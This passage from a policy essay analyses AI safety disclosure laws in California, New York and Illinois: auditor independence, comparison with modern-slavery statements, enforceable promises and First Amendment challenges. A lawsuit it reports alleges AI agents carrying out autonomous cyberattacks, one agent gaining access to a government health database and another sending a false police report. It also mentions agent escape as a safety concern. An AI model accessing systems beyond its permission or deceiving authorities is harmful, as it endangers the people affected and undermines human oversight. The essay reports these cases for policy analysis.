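### Objections to outside checks

Critics of compulsory audits worry first that an auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good experimental evidence for this worry and for a remedy. It studied pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants chose and paid their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen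 group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. The auditors in this group reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

AI auditors could work under the same arrangement, but repeat checks would catch fewer lies because judging whether a model is dangerous is far harder than measuring smoke from a chimney. Neither SB 813 nor AB 1405 requires the state to pay auditors or assign them to developers. AB 1405's independence standards may help, depending on how strict they turn out to be.

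An evaluator can depend on a company that doesn't pay it. METR took no money from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it used free computing credits, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It still needed the company's permission for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto publication of that smaller review, done a few weeks earlier. Anthropic redacted nothing in that case, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to be tactful. A legal right of access would remove that pressure, so compulsory audits should be more independent than voluntary ones in this respect.

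Outside checks are limited more by a shortage of experts than by a shortage of money. METR's assessment took about 28 person-weeks (two and a half full-time staff for a little over eleven weeks) to examine one question at one company. At that rate, examining ten such questions at each of five developers would take about 1,400 person-weeks, roughly the yearly work of 30 people. That is a small number for a government, but the people who can do this work are the ones AI companies want to hire. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, drew on the same small pool of people. By the time it appeared in November, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic, another to California's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers to OpenAI.

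The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to strengthen its evaluators. Steady public money would help. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million a year for the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would run a national system of independent verification organizations, according to LawAI, a legal research group. Congress has not passed it, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* warns that the question of overriding state laws makes its future uncertain. More people would also train as auditors if they knew that audits would be required, which is an argument for setting the start date well in advance, as Illinois has done.

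The cost of audits could also entrench the largest companies. If a thorough audit costs $2 million a year, that is 0.01% of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 0.4% for one with $500 million, a share forty times as large. The usual reply is to exempt small firms, as the American laws do with their $500 million threshold. An audit costing 0.4% of revenue is unlikely to decide whether a company at that threshold survives. The objection is stronger against California's November recommendations, because their baseline standards would apply to all AI companies. A start-up with 20 employees could not afford the testing that makes sense for OpenAI, so the legislature would have to scale the requirements to the danger of the model.

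Yearly audits may be too slow. METR published its review of the July models 16 weeks after the date the Risk Report covered, and by then Anthropic had newer models. If AI research is moving at twice its former speed, a report that arrives a year late will describe models the company has already replaced. Verifiers working inside the laboratories, as the September order suggested, could raise a concern before a model was in use, but they may find it harder to stay independent of the company's engineers after sharing an office with them for years.

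## Modern-slavery statements and AI safety frameworks compared

Most of the evidence on policy disclosure comes from modern-slavery laws, so how well it applies to AI depends on how closely AI developers resemble the companies those laws cover, such as clothing retailers. The table compares the two on seven points that affect whether disclosure changes conduct.

| | Modern-slavery statements | AI safety frameworks | Is disclosure likelier to work for AI? |
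|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | About 22,000 in Britain | Perhaps five to ten large developers in California | Yes, because outsiders can read every document |
| Expert readers per document | Far fewer than one | Several | Yes, if the document has something to check |
| Where the danger lies | Mostly with distant suppliers | Mostly inside the developer | Yes, because the firm can act directly and its staff can see whether it does |
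| Can outsiders test the product? | Rarely | Often for released models, not for internal ones | Yes, for released models |
| Frequency of harm | Constant but hidden | Small incidents are common, catastrophes hypothetical | Yes for small incidents, no for catastrophes |
| Liability for false statements | None under Britain's section 54 | Fines of up to $1 million, which only the state can seek | Slightly |
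| Pressure from rivals | To buy cheaply | To release first | No, because precautions cost time |

Most rows in the table favour AI, but some matter more than others. Good readers and testable products are of little use if a developer has promised nothing specific, and pressure from rivals gives it a reason to avoid specific promises.

### Few firms, many readers

California has not published a list of the developers that SB 53 covers. In 2025, *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have trained models above the computing threshold. That count is out of date. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which several nonprofits filed in November, calls Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, whose AI division was formerly xAI, "Frontier AI Companies". A few other large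 technology companies may also qualify.

New York's law covers much the same group, though the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that it applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. New York's new register should provide the first official count of covered developers. Illinois also aims its audits at large frontier developers. The European Union's law has a lower computing threshold and no revenue test, so it should cover more companies.

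AI frameworks are much easier to scrutinise because there are so few of them. A campaign group that spent an hour on each of 22,000 British statements would need about 13 people working for a year, while one person could spend a full week on each of ten AI frameworks and finish in ten weeks. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute have already graded the frameworks of most leading developers, and *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out to measure how developers change theirs without saying so.

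Stelling and colleagues suggest that investors could use frameworks to judge a developer's exposure to risk, and that companies building products on its models could see what liabilities they might inherit. But nobody seems to have shown that a framework has led an insurer to charge a lower premium or a bank to change suppliers. The frameworks' known readers are mostly watchdogs, researchers and officials.

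Corporate customers would also find it hard to rank the frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that they differ in how they define levels of risk, how often developers test their models, and whether developers promise to delete a dangerous model or only to pause work on it. Even a customer that could rank them would have only a handful of suppliers to choose from, and the safest might not sell the model the customer needs.

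### What outsiders can check

Nobody can tell by examining a shirt whether the person who picked the cotton was free to leave. A released AI model is much easier to check, because a researcher with an account can ask it for help with a cyberattack and compare the answer with the developer's promises. But people outside the company cannot test a model that the company uses only internally.

Training data is an exception, because it resembles a supply chain. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so a failure to extract the text does not show that the developer left it out. Outsiders also cannot find out by questioning a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or what the workers who labelled it earned. For those facts, they depend on the developer's word or on a complaint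 from someone involved, much as they do for conditions on a cotton farm.

Employees can see more of what a company does, but they need protection if they report it. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias. No court has yet tested his account. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover bias, so its whistleblower rules would not protect an engineer who warned only about bias.

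A developer's record of harm is a poor guide to its risk of causing the catastrophes that SB 53 is mainly about. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a more careful competitor has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first still has a 90% chance of a clean record (0.99¹⁰), and the second has a 99% chance. A customer who sees two clean records therefore learns almost nothing about which developer is more dangerous.

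Near misses could give readers more information. Platkin LLP alleges that after the July intrusion, developers investigated dozens, then hundreds, then thousands of autonomous cyberattacks and similar losses of control. The firm says one agent gained access to an Australian government health database and another sent a false report to Philadelphia's police. The complaint gives only the nonprofits' side, but if its numbers are roughly right, such events are common enough for the state to publish rates, as federal inspectors do for mine citations. Officials would need to define these events the same way for every company. They would also need to adjust for how much each company's agents are used, because otherwise the developer with the most customers would look the most reckless.

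Because reports under SB 53 are confidential, the public depends on other sources for now. The complaint cites The New York Times, the BBC and ABC News for three of the incidents in its opening paragraph.

### The race to release

A retailer that traces its cotton may have to charge a little more for shirts, while a developer that delays a model for safety tests may lose its lead, which is probably a far greater loss. Both would find precautions easier if their competitors took them too, but disclosure-only laws let each company decide for itself.

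Developers cannot safely solve this problem by agreement. ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit over an alleged unlawful agreement among the four companies to slow AI development. Whether or not the suit succeeds, it gives their lawyers a reason to advise against joint restraint. A law requiring every developer to run the same tests avoids this legal risk because developers don't need to make an agreement with competitors.

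### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The best argument for AI disclosure laws is that they can help legislators write better rules, even if readers put no pressure on developers. In Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is supposed to ease this dilemma by making companies, which have much of the expertise, show how they manage risk and on what evidence.

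The California expert report by Bommasani and colleagues made the same case before the law passed. It recommended several forms of "evidence-generating policy" because the science of testing AI was too immature to settle what the rules should be. In its findings in *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature also wrote that models from smaller companies might become dangerous and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

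On this view, SB 53 could succeed without changing any developer's conduct, provided that the state learned enough from it to pass a better law. This argument avoids the main weakness of disclosure laws meant to inform shoppers, because the information is intended for officials who can act on it.

Modern-slavery laws are one test of how quickly that happens. Britain passed section 54 in 2015, and eleven years later its Parliament was still considering a bill to make the reports more complete. Australia passed its Act in 2018 and announced a new criminal offence eight years later. American trade pressure helped bring about the change in both countries.

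Researchers could use modern-slavery statements to show that companies left out obvious risks or repeated boilerplate, which gave legislators evidence that the reporting law was working badly. To set a substantive standard, a legislature also needs to know where forced labour occurs and which precautions prevent it, and the statements contained little about either. AI frameworks could have the same shortcoming. If developers published vague frameworks, California would learn that the disclosures were poor, but not which safeguards stop an agent from escaping.

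California has moved much faster on AI. The November 2026 recommendations for state standards came less than fourteen months after SB 53 was signed. However, little of the evidence about the hacking incidents that preceded the recommendations came from SB 53, because state officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the July intrusion.

Defenders of SB 53 can fairly reply that the law had been in operation for only about six months by July. They can add that Bommasani and colleagues recommended disclosure as part of a package with outside checks, and that Ziosi and colleagues want California to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. But these recommendations support a law with the whole package, not SB 53 as it stands. If developers choose what to measure and which incidents qualify, the state's evidence will be least complete on the most serious problems.

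### Three disclosure fallacies

Some of the most useful criticism of AI disclosure comes from people who helped write the California report. Rishi Bommasani, one of its lead writers, and Daniel Ho, a senior adviser who also overturned the famous finding on restaurant grades, co-wrote *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* with Shen and other researchers. The paper examines laws on training data and identifies three fallacies, each a gap between what a disclosure law promises and what it delivers.

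The specification gap is the difference between a law's goal and the information it requires. California's AB 2013 makes developers publish high-level summaries of the data they used to train generative AI. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary may name a source and the dates of collection, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works. Shen and colleagues distinguish such descriptions from "membership access", which would give her a yes or no answer about a particular item. SB 53 has a similar gap, since readers who want to judge catastrophic risk get mainly a description of the developer's approach.

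The enforcement gap is the difference between what companies must disclose and what anyone does to check its accuracy. Shen and colleagues point out that even American food labels, the usual model for AI transparency, have this problem. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Carnegie report is more generous, saying that "trust but verify" empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. That description fits the general approach better than it fits SB 53 itself. The attorney general did obtain new facts from OpenAI, but only after a public scandal.

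The third gap is the familiar one between developers disclosing information and changing what they do. Guoman She's results from California suggest that this gap narrows where campaigners and investors are already watching. Many outsiders already watch AI developers, which is a reason to expect disclosure to affect their conduct more than it affects the average British firm's.

Shen and colleagues see two ways to close the specification gap. Legislators can demand more revealing disclosures, or engineers can develop ways to verify a claim while revealing less. For AI safety, the second might let an evaluator confirm that a developer ran a biological-weapons test and got the result it reported, without making the questions public. This would be useful because the full details of such a test could help people who want to cause harm.

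### When promises bind

A law that makes promises enforceable also makes them more expensive. Let B be the yearly value to a developer of making a promise, mostly in customers' trust. Let q be the chance in a given year that the promise becomes inconvenient, K the cost of keeping it when that happens, and p × F the expected penalty for breaking it. A developer in that position will choose whichever costs less, so it gains from making the promise only when

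B > q × min(K, p × F)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that promising to let an outside laboratory test every model before release is worth $2 million a year to a developer. Each year there is a 30% chance that waiting for the tests would cost the developer $10 million. If breaking the promise carries no penalty, the developer can make it for free and break it when waiting would be expensive. If the expected penalty is $8 million, breaking the promise is still cheaper than waiting, so the promise costs an average of 0.3 × $8 million, or $2.4 million a year. That is more than the promise is worth, so the developer drops it or adds the words "where appropriate".

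No fine would get this developer both to make the promise and to keep it. Keeping the promise would be cheaper than breaking it only if the fine exceeded $10 million, but the promise would then cost the developer $3 million a year, more than it is worth. A legal minimum solves this problem because the developer no longer chooses whether to promise.

Under SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the promise would cost the developer at most $300,000 a year, so the developer would make it and pay the fine when necessary. The fine alone is too small to explain why developers weakened their frameworks around the time the law passed. Competition, or fear of larger claims under other laws, is a better explanation.

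The law firm ZwillGen warns that AI developers who publish misleading statements may now face civil liability. It advises developers to gather their policies into a single framework and follow it rigorously. Anthropic and OpenAI instead wrote separate documents for the state.

### A weak law in place of a stronger one

A disclosure law can also do damage if legislators treat the problem as solved. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what SB 53 dropped from its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047: annual independent audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. *SB 53 FAQs* puts the cost of a training run at the law's threshold in the high tens of millions of dollars. For an $80 million run, SB 1047's maximum penalties would have been $8 million for a first violation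 and $24 million for later ones, compared with $1 million under SB 53.

SB 53 did not displace SB 1047, which the governor had already vetoed. New York offers better evidence of displacement, because it amended its law to resemble California's. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened the Californian law that New York then followed. Illinois is a counterexample, since it started from much the same model and added compulsory audits. The evidence from Britain is also mixed. Section 54 did not prevent the government from promising a duty to act, but it gave ministers a disclosure law to improve for a decade before they made that promise.

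The larger danger is a federal law that forbids states to go further. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan proposal that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years. The proposal, which has not become law, goes beyond disclosure because it includes some duty to act, but the three-year ban could block the audits due to start in Illinois and the standards that California is considering. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Newsom, who signed SB 53, as saying that it "does a little, not enough". If so, it would make a poor national maximum, even if it is a useful first step for one state.

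### The free-speech limit

In the United States, companies can challenge a disclosure law in court under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The outcome depends largely on how strictly judges examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, and most laws fail. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to much commercial speech, the interest must be substantial and the law must directly advance it. Judges are even more lenient about some requirements to state plain, uncontroversial facts about a product.

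In the conflict-minerals case, *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC*, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down the duty to say that products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The judges objected that the phrase made companies accept moral blame for a distant war. The court ruled in 2014 and confirmed its decision the following year, but it left in place the duties to investigate the minerals and file a report.

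*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) is closer to AI frameworks because it concerned a law that required companies to disclose their policies. California had required large social media companies to tell the state whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and how they dealt with them. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies take positions on politically contested subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. A law that requires companies to describe their own policies can therefore still be open to a First Amendment challenge.

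The same court drew a clearer line on 9 November 2026, in a challenge by business groups to California's two climate disclosure laws. According to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026), the court estimated that one law covers about 1,971 companies and the other about 2,675. The judges ruled differently on three kinds of disclosure:

| What companies must disclose | The court's preliminary view |
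|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Probably constitutional |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and others they do not control | Probably unconstitutional |
| How climate change may affect their business, and their plans for it | Probably unconstitutional |

WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the Scope 1 and 2 requirement survived because the figures are factual, concern the company's own operations and matter to investors. It also helped that the court credited studies showing that compulsory reporting had cut these emissions by about 7% to 8%. Those studies are further evidence in favour of fact disclosure.

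The state had no such evidence for emissions elsewhere in the supply chain. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) adds that companies would have had to collect those figures from suppliers or estimate them from industry averages, and the court thought neither method was accurate enough to justify the requirement. The judges held that the climate-risk reports required companies to make predictions and value judgements on a contested subject.

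A law requiring firms to publish measured facts about forced labour deep in their supply chains would resemble the part on suppliers' emissions. Modern-slavery statements need such facts to be informative, so the most useful version of such a law may be the hardest for American legislators to defend. California's 2010 Act is probably safer because it mainly covers a company's own efforts, though the ruling does not address it.

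SB 53 requires developers to disclose both facts and predictions. A developer's test result for its own model seems much like a company's figure for its own emissions. An account of when a future model might cause a catastrophe requires prediction, and a challenger could argue that the danger is politically contested. California could answer that a framework describes the developer's own product and safety procedures, and that the developer chooses its own thresholds and wording. California's argument seems the better one, but its case would be stronger if studies showed that AI disclosure reduces harm, and no such studies exist yet.

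### xAI's challenge and trade secrets

The most direct threat to AI disclosure is xAI's case against AB 2013. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" when it sued in December 2025. xAI argued that the law compels speech, takes its property by forcing it to reveal trade secrets, and is too vague.

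On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's training data disclosure law while xAI's case continued. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) explains that the property claim failed at this stage because xAI had described its secrets too abstractly. The judge accepted that dataset details could in theory be trade secrets, so a company with a more specific complaint might do better.

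xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and asked it on 18 November to reverse that decision. Popular AI reports that the court had not published a ruling by 28 November. If the judges applied strict scrutiny broadly, SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws could all be at risk, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organisation filed a brief against xAI, expects California to win. He also warns that repeated requests for injunctions could switch disclosure laws on and off unpredictably while models improve. A narrow ruling on trade secrets would threaten SB 53 less, because SB 53 already lets developers redact them, at some cost to what readers can learn.

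One reason the Ninth Circuit gave for rejecting the climate-risk reporting requirement was that California could pursue its goal by regulating emissions directly, which would restrict speech less. By the same reasoning, a state that could not require AI developers to describe their safety tests might still be able to require the testing itself.
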